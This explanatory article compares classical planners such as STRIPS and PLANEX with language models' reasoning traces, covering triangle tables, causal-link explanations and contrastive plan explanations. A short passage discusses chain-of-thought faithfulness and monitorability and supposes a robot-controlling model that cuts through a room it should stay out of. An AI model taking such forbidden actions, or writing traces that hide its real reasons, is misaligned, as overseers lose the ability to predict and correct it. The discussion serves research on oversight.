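# Inspectability by construction: symbolic plans and learned reasoning traces

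## What does "inspectable by construction" mean?

A system is inspectable by construction when its design guarantees that the record an observer reads is the same one the system uses to choose its actions, and that the record's meaning is fixed in advance. Many of the planning programs that artificial intelligence researchers built from about 1970 onwards had this property, at least in part. Many of the language models that now carry out long tasks write a passage of reasoning in ordinary language before they answer or act. Researchers disagree about how far people can rely on that passage as they could on a planning program's plan.

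### Planners, policies and reasoning models

A classical planner is a program that searches for actions that should lead from a starting state to a goal. These actions form a plan, which can be a full sequence or a partial order that leaves the order of some steps open. The planner works from a domain model, written by hand, that lists what must be true before each action and what the action makes true or false. Many later planners adapted their notation for this from STRIPS, a 1971 planner.

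A learned policy also selects actions, but it doesn't need a list of steps. It is a function that takes in the current situation, such as a camera image or a stretch of text, and outputs an action or a probability for each possible action. In modern systems the function is usually a neural network, a large arrangement of simple numerical operations. The strengths of these operations, called weights, come from training, and nobody writes down what a particular weight stands for. In reinforcement learning, which is one way to train such a network, the system tries actions, a scoring rule assigns a reward to the result, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded actions more likely.

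A language model is a network of this sort that reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program then picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write intermediate text before it answers or acts. That text is the reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought in much of the research literature. Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues, in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, object to such names because they imply that the tokens resemble the steps a person would take. The term "reasoning trace" is still in use, and in its plainest sense it means output that comes before the solution.

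### Fetching a box

Suppose that a robot stands in room A and has to fetch a box from room B. A planner might produce this plan:

1. Go from room A to room B.
2. Pick up the box.
3. Go from room B to room A.
4. Put down the box.

A separate program, the executor, goes through the list in order and runs the routine for each line. In the domain model, "pick up" requires the robot and the box to be in the same room and the gripper to be empty, and it results in the robot holding the box. If someone deletes line 2, the robot returns without the box.

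A reasoning model could also control the same robot by issuing commands. It might begin by writing, "The box is next door. That door was shut earlier, so I'll check it on the way. Then I'll pick up the box and bring it back." After that it writes a command to go to room B. A program executes the command but not the paragraph. The paragraph can still affect the command, because the network takes its own earlier text as input when it computes the next token, but the original request and the trained weights also affect it. If someone deletes the sentence about the door, the robot may or may not still check the door, and one would have to run it to find out.

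### Three tests

The difference between the two records comes down to three questions.

- Used: does the system use the record to select the action?
- Fixed in meaning: did somebody settle, before the system ran, what each element of the record stands for?
- Complete: does the record include everything that can change the action?

The four-line plan passes all three when the question is which step the robot takes next. The executor has no other source of steps, the domain model defines each step, and nothing outside the list can reorder them. The list does not show why the planner chose this plan over another. Nothing in the design ensures that the paragraph passes any of the three. It may well influence the command, but it doesn't have to. Its words have their usual English meaning for the reader, but nobody has defined what "check it" does inside the network. The request and the weights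 lie outside the paragraph.

The paragraph's clear English does not help with any of this. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) grade traces for legibility from 0 to 4, and their rubric allows a trace to count as legible even if its reasoning is confused or uninformative about the model's final output. They separately grade coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. A trace in a language the reader cannot understand may score full marks for coverage. Even full coverage does not guarantee completeness in the sense above, because a trace can contain a sufficient argument for the answer but omit another influence without which the answer would have been different.

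The tests don't require readability either. If a planner printed its steps as code numbers, the list would still pass, although an observer would need the key to understand it.

Inspectability also depends on which text the observer has. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish the model's internal activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it runs), the raw trace, a processed version that a provider may release in its place, and the explanation shown in an interface. Each step away from the activations can lose information or add distortion. For instance, a summary may drop the hesitations and corrections in the raw trace and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Someone who has only the summary is reading text that the network never took as input and so could not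 have used.

Completeness is a hard standard for reasoning traces to meet. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) point out that a trace which gave every influence in full would amount to a transcript of the forward pass, the run of the network that produces a token. They ask only that the trace state the key factors and steps that shaped the answer, but they concede that which factors count as key is underspecified. The box plan can be complete because its executor is so simple that four lines can hold everything it acts on.

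### Smith's hypothesis

*Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, Brian Cantwell Smith's 1982 doctoral thesis at MIT, precisely stated the idea that the structures people read should also produce the machine's behaviour. Smith called this the knowledge representation hypothesis and said that most AI researchers had adopted it. It holds that any intelligent machine will contain structures that outside observers naturally read as statements of what the machine knows. It also holds that these same structures, whatever observers make of them, "play a formal but causal and essential role in engendering the behaviour" that shows the knowledge. For example, if people say a program knows that dinosaurs were warm-blooded, the hypothesis implies that the program contains a structure they would read as that statement, and that this structure helps determine how the program answers questions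 about dinosaur habitats.

"Formal" here means that the machinery reacts only to the shape of the structures. Smith's example is an interpreter for the programming language Lisp, which returns 5 for the sum of 2 and 3 without understanding that the numeral 2 denotes the number two. If a programmer renames "pick up" to "X7" throughout the robot's software, the robot behaves as before. Since the label doesn't affect the robot's behavior, the meaning observers naturally read into it can be wrong, so the test of fixed meaning has to be somewhat stricter than Smith's condition. A domain model lists the conditions and effects of the action behind the label, so two readers who disagree about "pick up" can look it up.

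Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, illustrate Smith's conditions with two tiny programs that print the same answers to questions about colour: snow is white, grass is green and the sky is (mistakenly) yellow. One program pairs each question with a sentence to print. The other keeps a separate store of facts, including that grass is made of vegetation and that vegetation is green, together with a rule that a thing has the colour of what it is made of. Only in the second program can someone point to "vegetation is green" as a reason for the answer about grass, and change that answer by changing the fact. Brachman and Levesque also note that building the knowledge into specialised procedures almost always gives better performance, so a designer who wants readable reasons will often have to sacrifice some performance.

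Even the program with the store fails the test of completeness in a small way. If someone adds the fact that grass is brown above the rule about materials, the program prints brown, but if they add it below the rule, the program still prints green because it stops at the first answer it finds. A reader who takes the lines for a plain list of facts will miss that their order changes the behaviour. Smith's hypothesis allows this, because it requires the readable structures to be essential to the behaviour, not to be the only things that affect it.

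Smith saw no reason to accept the strong form of the hypothesis, that knowing must work through representations, and he was sceptical even of the weaker claim that one could build a machine that knows things in this way. He also treated whether a machine can report on itself as a separate question. A program can consist of readable structures without having access to them. Some systems of the time did have that access. Doyle's TMS, one of Smith's examples, kept explicit records of which beliefs depended on which and of its reasons for accepting a conclusion, and those records affected its further inferences. A reasoning model, by contrast, easily produces reports on itself, although nobody built it out of readable structures.

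### Beliefs as separate causes

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), writing as philosophers of mind, took up the question of whether a neural network contains anything that could meet Smith's conditions in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. They argued that everyday psychology treats beliefs as functionally discrete (a person can gain or lose one while the rest stay the same), as semantically interpretable (each is the belief that something is so) and as causes of behaviour. They called this cluster of claims propositional modularity.

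Their example of Inspector Clouseau illustrates the causal part. Clouseau believes that the butler claims to have spent the evening at the village hotel and to have come back on the morning train. He also believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either of these last two beliefs would be enough for him to infer that the butler is lying. In everyday psychology, we assume that there is normally a fact about whether he inferred it from one belief, the other or both, and that one of them may have played no part on this occasion. A written explanation can therefore misstate the reasoning behind a conclusion even if every sentence in it is true and the argument is sound. This would happen if Clouseau cited the hotel in his notebook but had inferred the lie from his belief about the train.

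Ramsey and colleagues then described a network for which they thought such questions had no answer. It had sixteen input units, four units in the middle and one output unit. They trained it to judge sixteen propositions, such as "dogs have fur", until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. Psychologists' older models of memory often gave each proposition its own node, so one could remove that node without changing the rest, or check whether a particular search had activated it. In the trained network, every answer depends on many weights, and each weight helps to store many propositions. When Ramsey and colleagues trained a second network on the same sixteen propositions and one more, its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and no identifiable part of the difference corresponded to the extra proposition.

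Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if networks of this kind are the right account of human memory, then beliefs as people ordinarily conceive of them do not exist. They took no position on whether the account is right. That uncertainty is partly removed for an artificial system that consists of such a network, because the network is the system and not a theory about it. But the network might still store its propositions in separate pieces that are hard to find, an objection Ramsey and colleagues themselves considered. A toy network of 21 units cannot settle whether a modern language model does this. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) turns the question into an engineering problem called thought logging, which is to build a separate system that takes the algorithmic facts about an AI system and lists its beliefs, desires and similar states over time. Unlike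 a reasoning trace, which the network itself outputs, such a log would come from examining the network's internals.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

Work on reasoning traces uses two properties that come in degrees, and people often run them together.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects the computation that produced the output. For a single step of a trace to be faithful, Li and colleagues require that the network's activations encode the step's content and that this encoding contribute causally to the output. Ramsey and colleagues set a similar requirement for beliefs. Nobody can yet read the computation directly, so researchers often measure faithfulness through behaviour. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) adopts a method in which a predictor sees a model's answer and trace for one question and has to predict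 the model's answer to a slightly altered question. The score depends on how much better the predictor does with the trace than without it.

Bürger and colleagues adopt Guan and colleagues' definition of monitorability: "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions". The monitor may be a person or another model. The property may concern the outcome (did the robot take the wrong box?), the process (did the model consider the shut door?) or an influence (did a remark in the request change the route?). To test for an influence, an experimenter makes a change that alters the model's answer, then checks whether the monitor can tell from the trace that the change had an effect. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the trace, so an expert may be able to monitor a trace that a novice can't.

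Faithfulness is how accurately the trace reflects the computation behind the output. Monitorability depends on what a monitor can correctly predict from the evidence it has, including the trace.

Li and colleagues argue that evidence of a trace's faithfulness does not by itself establish that a monitor can use it to predict behavior, or vice versa. Suppose the robot's model writes a remark about saving time whenever it is about to cut through a room it should stay out of. A monitor could learn to predict the shortcut from the remark, even if the remark played no part in producing the shortcut. Conversely, a trace could describe the computation correctly but use a geometrical argument that the monitor could not follow. That trace would be faithful but would give the monitor no warning.

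## How did a classical planner's plan produce and explain its actions?

The 1971 program STRIPS planned actions for a robot at Stanford Research Institute. A person gave it a goal, such as having a certain box in room 1, and it searched for a list of actions that would achieve the goal. A second program, PLANEX, then ran the list on the robot.

### States and actions

*STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) represented a state of the world as a set of statements in formal logic. Some were plain facts, such as the position of a box, and others were general rules, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. A theorem prover worked out what followed from these statements. Many later planners, like the example below, use only plain facts, each of which is either in the set or not.

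The description of an action has three parts. The preconditions are the facts that must hold before the action. The delete list contains the facts that may stop being true because of it, and the add list contains the facts that become true. If the preconditions of action *a* all hold in state *s*, the next state is

*s′* = (*s* − delete(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

The program takes the current set of facts, removes everything on the action's delete list, then adds everything on its add list. The order matters. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) gave the action of going through a door a delete list that covers any fact about which room the robot is in. If the program added the new room before deleting, it would erase the new room as well as the old one.

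Any fact on neither list stays as it was. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) explained why they chose this convention in *STRIPS*, a technical note written while the system was still unfinished. An earlier system by Cordell Green treated the whole planning problem as one theorem to prove, and it needed a separate axiom for everything that an action left alone, such as an axiom stating that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. After each imagined move, Green's system might have to prove again that a box was still in its place. This difficulty is called the frame problem. With the STRIPS convention, nobody has to write these axioms and the program doesn't have to repeat these proofs, but if an action's description omits an effect, the program goes on treating the old fact as true.

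Fikes and Nilsson also distinguished an operator, which is the description of an action, from an action routine, which is the program that makes the robot move. When STRIPS applies the "push" operator to a set of facts, it changes the set but does not move the box. The routine runs later, if the step is in the final plan and the executor reaches it.

### A box behind a shut door

Suppose that the robot is in room 1, the box is in room 2 and the door between them is shut. The goal is to have the box in room 1. Three actions are available, in a simplified form of the ones that Fikes and colleagues used in 1972. (Theirs also required the robot to be next to the door before opening it, for instance.)

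| Action | Preconditions | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door | robot in room 1; door shut | door shut | door open |
| Go to room 2 | robot in room 1; door open | robot in room 1 | robot in room 2 |
| Push the box to room 1 | robot in room 2; box in room 2; door open | robot in room 2; box in room 2 | robot in room 1; box in room 1 |

STRIPS works backward from the goal, so it finds the last step of the plan first. It tries to prove "box in room 1" from the starting facts and fails, so it looks for an action whose add list would let the proof continue, and finds "push". The preconditions of "push" become a subgoal, which STRIPS handles in the same way. The robot must be in room 2, which "go" would achieve, and "go" requires an open door, which "open the door" would achieve. The preconditions of "open the door" already hold, so STRIPS can apply that action to the starting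 facts, then apply "go" to the result, and then "push".

The states along the way are as follows.

| Moment | Robot | Box | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | room 1 | room 2 | shut |
| After "open the door" | room 1 | room 2 | open |
| After "go to room 2" | room 2 | room 2 | open |
| After "push the box to room 1" | room 1 | room 1 | open |

If we delete "open the door" and keep the other two lines, the plan starts with "go to room 2", which requires the robot to be in room 1 and the door to be open. The robot is in room 1, but the door is shut. The plan fails at this step, before the robot has moved, because the fact "door open" is missing. Anyone who has the table of actions can check this by hand.

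### What each step is for

The example works because each step's preconditions are already true when it runs, either from the start or because of an earlier step. A causal link records one such dependence, where a step makes a condition true for a later step or for the goal. The plan has eight links, shown in the table below. Each column is a source, each row is a step or goal that depends on a source, and each fact is one link.

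| Needed by | From the start | From "open" | From "go" | From "push" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door | robot in room 1; door shut | | | |
| Go to room 2 | robot in room 1 | door open | | |
| Push the box to room 1 | box in room 2 | door open | robot in room 2 | |
| Goal | | | | box in room 1 |

Deleting "open the door" removes a whole column and two links. The first link runs to "go", so the shortened plan stops there.

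Another step can break a link by undoing the fact that connects its two steps. Suppose the goal also requires the door to be shut at the end, so the plan needs a fourth step, "shut the door". This step deletes "door open", which "go" and "push" both rely on. In planners that store links explicitly, "shut the door" is called a threat to the link if it could come between "open" and either of those steps. The planner removes the threat by placing "shut the door" after "push".

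Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues (2012), in *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*, used causal links to answer the question of why a given step is in a plan. Their system answers with a proof that the step is necessary, and two of its rules are enough for the box example:

1. A step is necessary if it makes a condition of the goal true.
2. A step is necessary if it makes true a precondition of another step that is itself necessary.

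"Push" is necessary by the first rule. "Go" is necessary by the second, because the push requires the robot to be in room 2. "Open" is necessary because "go" requires an open door. In plain English, the robot opens the door so that it can go to room 2, so that it can push the box to room 1, as the person asked. A shorter proof that "open" is necessary skips "go", since the push itself requires an open door.

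Seegebarth and colleagues worked with plans that combine causal links with a hierarchy, in which the planner uses predefined methods to break large tasks into smaller steps. Two further rules let the system justify a step by the task it came from. In their example, a user is e-mailing a picture from a phone, and the system explains why the user has to enter the photo album. Selecting a picture requires the phone to be in album mode, and pressing "send by e-mail" requires a selected picture. The press came from breaking down the task "send picture", which was part of the original problem. The system can also derive causal links between the large tasks and explain that displaying the picture provides the selection that sending it requires. This helps with plans of hundreds of steps, where an explanation based on the smallest steps could include dozens of links. The prototype found its proofs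 within a few seconds. Turning a proof into text or speech was a separate stage, which the paper did not cover.

Each line of such a proof is either a link or breakdown that the planner recorded, or follows from these by a stated rule. If the planner is sound, the explanation correctly describes what the step does in the plan. It doesn't cover why the planner selected this plan over other possible ones.

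A step can still be pointless even if it is necessary under these rules. In one of the first tasks that Fikes and Nilsson published, the robot had to turn on a light switch that was too high for it to reach. The task was hypothetical, as the robot could neither climb boxes nor work light switches. STRIPS produced six steps: go to box 1, climb onto it, climb off it, push it to the switch, climb onto it, turn on the light. The first climb achieves nothing useful, but the two rules count both it and the climb off as necessary. Pushing requires the robot to be on the floor, where climbing off puts it, and climbing off requires it to be on the box, where the first climb puts it. The plan fails if either step is deleted alone, but works if both are. Fikes and Nilsson blamed the detour on the search, which tended to follow one line of steps to its end before trying others. A proof from causal links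 shows how a step serves its plan, but a reader who wants to know whether the goal could be reached without that step has to look for another plan.

### How Shakey chose its next step

The robot, Shakey, was a battery-powered vehicle with a television camera, touch sensors and a bar for pushing boxes. A radio link connected it to the computer that ran the programs. By 1972 it was working in an area of seven rooms and eight doors. Its wheels slipped and its sensors made mistakes, so an executor that just ran the lines of a plan in order would soon have been acting on false assumptions. Making a new plan after every action would have dealt with this, but Fikes and colleagues considered it too inefficient, so they had PLANEX use the structure of the existing plan.

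Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, described the first version, which stored the plan in the triangular arrangement of the link table above. The 1972 version, the triangle table, also kept the effects that no later step needed and marked those that a later step did need. Nilsson (1985), in *Triangle Tables*, proposed developing the format into a general programming language for robots.

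PLANEX uses the link table to find a kernel for each step, which is the set of facts that must hold before the step for it and all later steps to succeed. One can calculate the kernels backwards from the goal. The last kernel contains the goal conditions. The kernel before any step contains that step's preconditions and everything in the following kernel that the step does not add. In the table, a step's kernel is the block of cells from its own row and the rows below it, in the columns to the left of its own column.

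| Kernel | Facts that must hold | What PLANEX does |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | box in room 1 | stop, the task is done |
| 3 | robot in room 2; box in room 2; door open | push the box to room 1 |
| 2 | robot in room 1; box in room 2; door open | go to room 2 |
| 1 | robot in room 1; box in room 2; door shut | open the door |

Before every action, PLANEX tests the kernels against the current facts, from the highest number down, and acts on the first one that holds. If nothing unexpected happens, the highest true kernel is 1, then 2, then 3, then 4, and the plan runs in its original order. If someone has already opened the door, kernel 2 holds at the start and the robot goes straight to room 2. If someone carries the box into room 1 while the robot is on its way, kernel 4 holds and the robot stops. If the routine for opening the door runs but the door stays shut, kernel 1 is still the highest true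 kernel, so PLANEX issues the same step again. If the box has gone to a third room, no kernel holds, and PLANEX calls STRIPS for a new plan. It passes every kernel to STRIPS as a possible goal, because a short new plan that makes any one of them true lets the robot resume the old plan.

The same procedure would have avoided the useless climb in the light-switch plan. Once the robot is on the floor next to the box, the kernel for pushing already holds, so PLANEX would skip both climbing steps and push the box. Fikes and colleagues mention this as a by-product of testing the kernels in reverse order.

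Fikes traced a longer case on paper. The robot has to push three boxes together, but some of its stored facts are wrong. They give the wrong location for box 1, which is already next to box 2, they omit another box, and they list the door to room 2 as open when it is shut. The plan's first step is to go to box 1. On the way, the robot bumps into the unlisted box, takes a picture and adds the box to its facts. None of the tested facts has changed, so PLANEX issues the same step again. This time the robot reaches the listed location of box 1, finds nothing there and corrects the location. "Box 1 next to box 2" now follows from the facts, so PLANEX skips the step of pushing them together and sends the robot to room 2. The robot finds the door shut. No kernel holds any more, so STRIPS makes a new plan that fetches box 3 through a third room. The final step of the original plan then completes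 the task.

In the 1972 version, PLANEX could also change the details of a step. STRIPS now replaced the names in a finished plan with variables, then repeated its proofs of the preconditions to see which variables had to stand for the same thing. In the box-fetching plan, the room that the robot enters has to be the room that contains the box. The room where the robot starts and the room where the box ends up can differ, although they were the same in the original problem. On one run, Shakey was supposed to pass through a second room into a third but found a box blocking the door between them. PLANEX found different values for the variables that would make the first kernel true, and Shakey reached the third room through a fourth.

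STRIPS could also use one of these generalised plans, or part of one, as a single large action when planning. To extract the part it needed, it went through the columns of the triangle table from right to left and dropped every step whose effects were not needed for a remaining step or a wanted result. In an example from Fikes and colleagues, this reduced a seven-step plan to three steps. Seegebarth and colleagues' two rules rest on the same reasoning, which STRIPS used forty years earlier to remove steps. With stored plans, STRIPS took under 5 minutes instead of about 14 on a problem of pushing three boxes together, and it found an 11-step plan that it could not find without them.

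### Checking a plan and finding one

Checking a plan against a domain model works like the table of states for the box. The checker starts with the initial facts, confirms that the first step's preconditions are among them, applies the delete and add lists, and moves on to the next step. After the last step, it confirms that the goal holds. This takes a single pass, and the work at each step depends only on the number of facts in that action's description. Planning researchers commonly use a program called VAL for this kind of check. It takes the domain model, the problem and the plan as separate inputs. The result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the plan, and people have since used validators on plans written by language models.

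A plan that leaves the order of some steps open is harder to check because it stands for many sequences. Ten steps in no fixed order allow 3,628,800 of them. Causal links make it unnecessary to try each one. Seegebarth and colleagues give two conditions that together ensure every permitted order can run and reaches the goal: every precondition of every step has a link from an earlier step, and no step that undoes the linked fact can fall between the two. A planner can therefore store the links with the plan as a reason to believe that it works. Baier, Keane and colleagues, in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, trace this practice to early work on adapting old plans to new problems. A prominent example they give is the validation structures of Kambhampati and Hendler (1992), which attach to a plan an explanation of why it is valid.

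Finding out whether a plan exists is much harder. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that this question is PSPACE-complete when states consist of plain facts, as in the box example. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using an amount of memory at most polynomial in the size of the problem, however long it takes. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it belongs to this class and a computer can efficiently translate every other problem in the class into it. Nobody has found a fast general method for any PSPACE-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, although nobody has proved it.

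*Planning and Optimization*, Helmert and Röger's (2025) course at the University of Basel, teaches a proof that the computation of any simple computer with limited memory can be written as a planning problem. One set of facts describes the computer's internal state, another the position it is reading, and another the symbol in each memory cell. The actions change these facts exactly as the computer would, and the goal is its "yes" state. A plan exists if and only if the computer eventually answers yes, so a method that could quickly decide whether plans exist could quickly answer any question that such a computer can answer. The result also holds for deciding whether a plan exists within a given cost.

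Simplifying the actions does little to make the problem easier. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, cite Bylander's result that the problem is still PSPACE-complete when every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. "Open the door" and "go to room 2" are actions of that size. With one precondition and one effect, the problem is still NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely, and its exact complexity is an open question.

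Plans can be enormously long. In one example, a row of 30 lamps starts with every lamp off, and the goal is to have them all on. A person may turn on a lamp only if every lamp to its right is on, and doing so turns all of those off. Thirty short action descriptions are enough to state this problem, but the lamps behave like the digits of a binary counter, so the only plan takes 1,073,741,823 steps. It is easy to see that a plan exists, but writing it out would be impractical. Checking a plan is fast only relative to the plan's length, so checking this one would still take a long time. *Tractable Plan Existence Does Not Imply Tractable Plan Generation* similarly identifies a class of problems for which a planner's running time is at most a polynomial in the combined size of the problem and its solution. For these problems, the planner can usually output the first steps before it has finished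 the rest. For STRIPS-style planning with full first-order logic, no program can decide in every case whether a plan exists.

Someone overseeing a planner therefore doesn't have to repeat the search or trust the program that did it. If the plan is short enough, they can check it themselves.

A similar division appears when language models answer questions about planning. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters. Larger models and longer reasoning traces helped with judging single steps and validating plans, but hardly helped with judging which states and actions are reachable.

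### The three tests

Shakey's plans pass the first test, which is that the system uses the record to select the action. PLANEX took every step from the table it was executing, and when it needed a new plan, STRIPS supplied one in the same form.

They pass the second test, fixed meaning, for planning, because people wrote every operator's preconditions and effects in advance. These definitions fix what the operator means, but not what its action routine does. Fikes and colleagues gave STRIPS a full description of opening a door, with preconditions and effects like the ones above, but noted that the routine behind it was "fictitious". STRIPS could therefore have produced the three-line plan for the box even though Shakey could not have carried out the first line.

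How completely a plan accounts for the robot's actions depends on which records the observer has. The four-line plan in the first section was complete because its executor followed the lines in order. PLANEX can skip steps, repeat them and fill in their details afresh, so an observer who has only the list may expect the robot to open the door and instead see it drive to room 2. To predict the next step, the observer needs the triangle table, the rule for testing kernels and the robot's current facts, which typically numbered about 160, including general rules. With all of these, the observer can usually work out the next step by hand. If two different doors would satisfy the same kernel, though, the choice depends on which one the theorem prover finds first, which the table doesn't show. The table also doesn't show how the robot carries out each step. For "go to box 1", for example, the routine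 worked out its own route across the floor.

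## What did a readable plan leave hidden?

Anyone who has a plan and its domain model can check whether the steps lead to the goal. To find out why the planner chose those steps over others, they have to look at its search, which is much harder to read.

### How a planner settles on a plan

Many modern planners use heuristic search. The program starts from the initial state, generates the states that are one action away, and keeps a list of those it hasn't explored yet. It gives each state on the list a heuristic value, which estimates how far the state is from the goal, and explores the state with the lowest value next. A common way to estimate this distance is to ignore the actions' delete lists, so that a fact stays true once it becomes true, and count the steps that a plan for this easier problem would need. For the box behind the shut door, the estimate is three at the start, two once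 the door is open and one once the robot is in room 2, so the search goes straight to the goal.

Larger problems have very many states, and the estimates are often wrong. If Shakey's seven rooms and eight doors had contained ten boxes, each of which could be in any room, the boxes, robot and doors could have been arranged in 7¹⁰ × 7 × 2⁸ ways, or about 506 billion.

A search trace, the log of the options that the program generated and examined, could list every comparison. But a typical entry would show only that the program explored one state before another because its number was 14 and the other's was 15, or because the numbers were equal and it had generated that state first. Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni, in *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions*, argue that users gain little from heuristic values or from the steps of the algorithm rewritten in English. In their view,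 a planner justifies its choice by showing that its actions are at least as good as the ones the user would have picked.

### "Why A rather than B?"

A system can give such a demonstration by making the planner solve the problem again with the user's alternative built in. In *Model-Based Contrastive Explanations for Explainable Planning*, Krarup, Cashmore and colleagues use the example of a robot that starts at waypoint 0 and has to visit five waypoints, some joined by one-way connections.

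| Plan | Route | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 2, 1, 2, 5, 3, 5, 0, 4 | 19.80 |
| Without the move from 1 to 2 | 0, 2, 5, 3, 5, 2, 1, 0, 4 | 20.81 |

The original route looks wasteful because the robot goes to waypoint 1 and straight back to 2. If a user asks why it makes the move back, the system bars that move, runs the planner again and compares the two plans. The plan without the move takes 1.01 time units longer. The user might also ask why the robot later goes from 2 to 5 rather than from 2 to 4. No plan exists with that change, because the robot would still have to visit 3 and 5, and no connection leads out of waypoint 4.

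The system builds the user's question into the planning problem. To force an action into the plan, for instance, it adds a new fact, meaning "this action has been done", to both the action's add list and the goals. Any plan that solves the altered problem must then contain the action.

People do seem to ask contrastive questions about plans. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed three animated plans to 15 people with no background in planning. In the plans, a family crossed a river, trucks and aeroplanes delivered packages, and a robot arranged objects on a grid. The participants wrote down 168 questions, of which the researchers classed 151 (89.9%) as contrastive questions about the plan. The instructions for two of the videos limited participants to questions about decisions or actions in the plan, but the proportion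 of "why" questions was just as high for the first video, where they could ask anything. The 89.9% figure depends on a generous reading of "contrastive", because 75 of the 151 questions asked why an action was in the plan rather than left out, which is hard to tell apart from a plain "why?".

It can be hard to tell which alternative a person has in mind. In an example from Borgo and colleagues, a plan uses two trucks to deliver two packages, but the user wants to keep one truck in reserve. The user asks for package 1 to go into truck 1, which carries package 2 in the original plan. When the planner replans from scratch with this requirement, it moves package 2 to truck 2 and still uses both trucks. When it keeps the original plan up to the user's change and replans only from there, one truck makes both deliveries. But in a variant where the second driver starts a long way from the trucks,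 the plan still has that driver walk to them, although the driver already there could make both deliveries alone. Planning the parts before and after the change separately removes the walk. Borgo and colleagues note that this method can also lose the context of a request.

A comparison of this kind also doesn't show how the planner made its choice. The planner may never have considered the user's alternative before the user asked about it. When Krarup and colleagues tested their 2021 system with randomly generated questions, the constrained problems often led to better plans than the original. In those cases there was no good reason to choose A over B, and the search had not found the better plan in the time it had. A failure to find a plan for B also doesn't prove that none exists. The system only reports the failure, and the user has to interpret it.

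The extra planning was usually quick. The median increase was below 4 seconds for every problem tested, but one problem about stacking crates, which originally took 245 seconds, took up to 117 seconds longer after a question. In a separate test, the researchers asked up to twelve questions in a row about each of 30 problems, keeping every earlier constraint. After the twelfth question, the planner still found a plan for 20 of the problems within the five-minute limit.

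Krarup and colleagues then asked 20 volunteers to explore a warehouse plan with the system. Ten saw each new plan beside the original with the differences and costs highlighted, and the other ten saw the two plans without highlighting. The median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without. Both groups could make the planner try alternatives, so the comparison tested the benefit of highlighting. The study measured satisfaction rather than understanding, and some participants who saw the highlighting still wanted to know the logic behind particular actions.

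A later study by Krarup, Coles and colleagues, *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, asked 20 people to explain why a constraint had made a plan worse or impossible. In one task, a driver had to deliver meat to a butcher and cereal to a grocer, and the plan took longer with an unrefrigerated truck. A good answer was that the meat would spoil after 21 minutes, so the truck had to visit the butcher first, by a longer route. If the rule about spoiling is removed from the problem, both trucks take equally long, so the rule is a cause of the difference. The researchers call such a removal an abstraction, and they could match 94% of the 160 explanations to at least one. It's hard to explain a difference without mentioning some feature of the problem, so such a high figure is not very surprising.

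Of the 265 abstractions the researchers extracted, 48 were errors, because they made no difference to the gap between the plans. In a task about a satellite, many participants blamed the delay on the time needed to switch on and calibrate a second instrument, although the satellite could do this while doing other things. They gave this wrong reason even though they had a full description of the problem and an optimal plan in front of them.

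### What a step is for

The causal links of the previous section do not explain why a planner preferred one plan to another, and Lindner and Olz argue in *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links* that they can also give the wrong account of what a step contributes. Suppose that a robot has to serve a coke and also make sure that there is coke in the fridge at the end. The fridge has room for one can, so the robot can refill it only when it is empty. Serving the coke empties the fridge, so there is a causal link from serving to refilling. Such a link is usually worded as "the robot serves the coke so that it can refill the fridge", even though serving the coke is itself one of the robot's goals.

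The same thing happens with the box if the door has to be shut at the end. "Open the door" satisfies a precondition of "shut the door", so the rules of Seegebarth and colleagues allow a proof that the robot must open the door in order to shut it. Every line of the proof is correct. But the open door both lets the robot reach the box and makes it necessary to shut the door afterwards, and a causal link has the same form in both cases.

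Sometimes a plan has no link between an action and the reason for it. If a robot passes too close to someone and then apologises, it apologises because it passed too close. But a robot can apologise at any time, so the apology needn't have a precondition that the earlier action satisfies.

Lindner and Olz propose a counterfactual test. A fact makes an action necessary if, had the fact been false at that moment, the robot could have skipped that action, and perhaps some later ones, and still reached the goal. If the door had been shut after the robot pushed the box through, the robot could have skipped "shut the door", so the open door makes that step necessary. The test also handles the fridge and the apology. A program can find causal links in polynomial time, but Lindner and Olz prove that deciding whether a fact makes an action necessary is NP-complete, so the work may grow exponentially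 with the length of the plan. On a real robot with a three-step plan, their program produced all its explanations in 120 milliseconds.

### Rules without reasons

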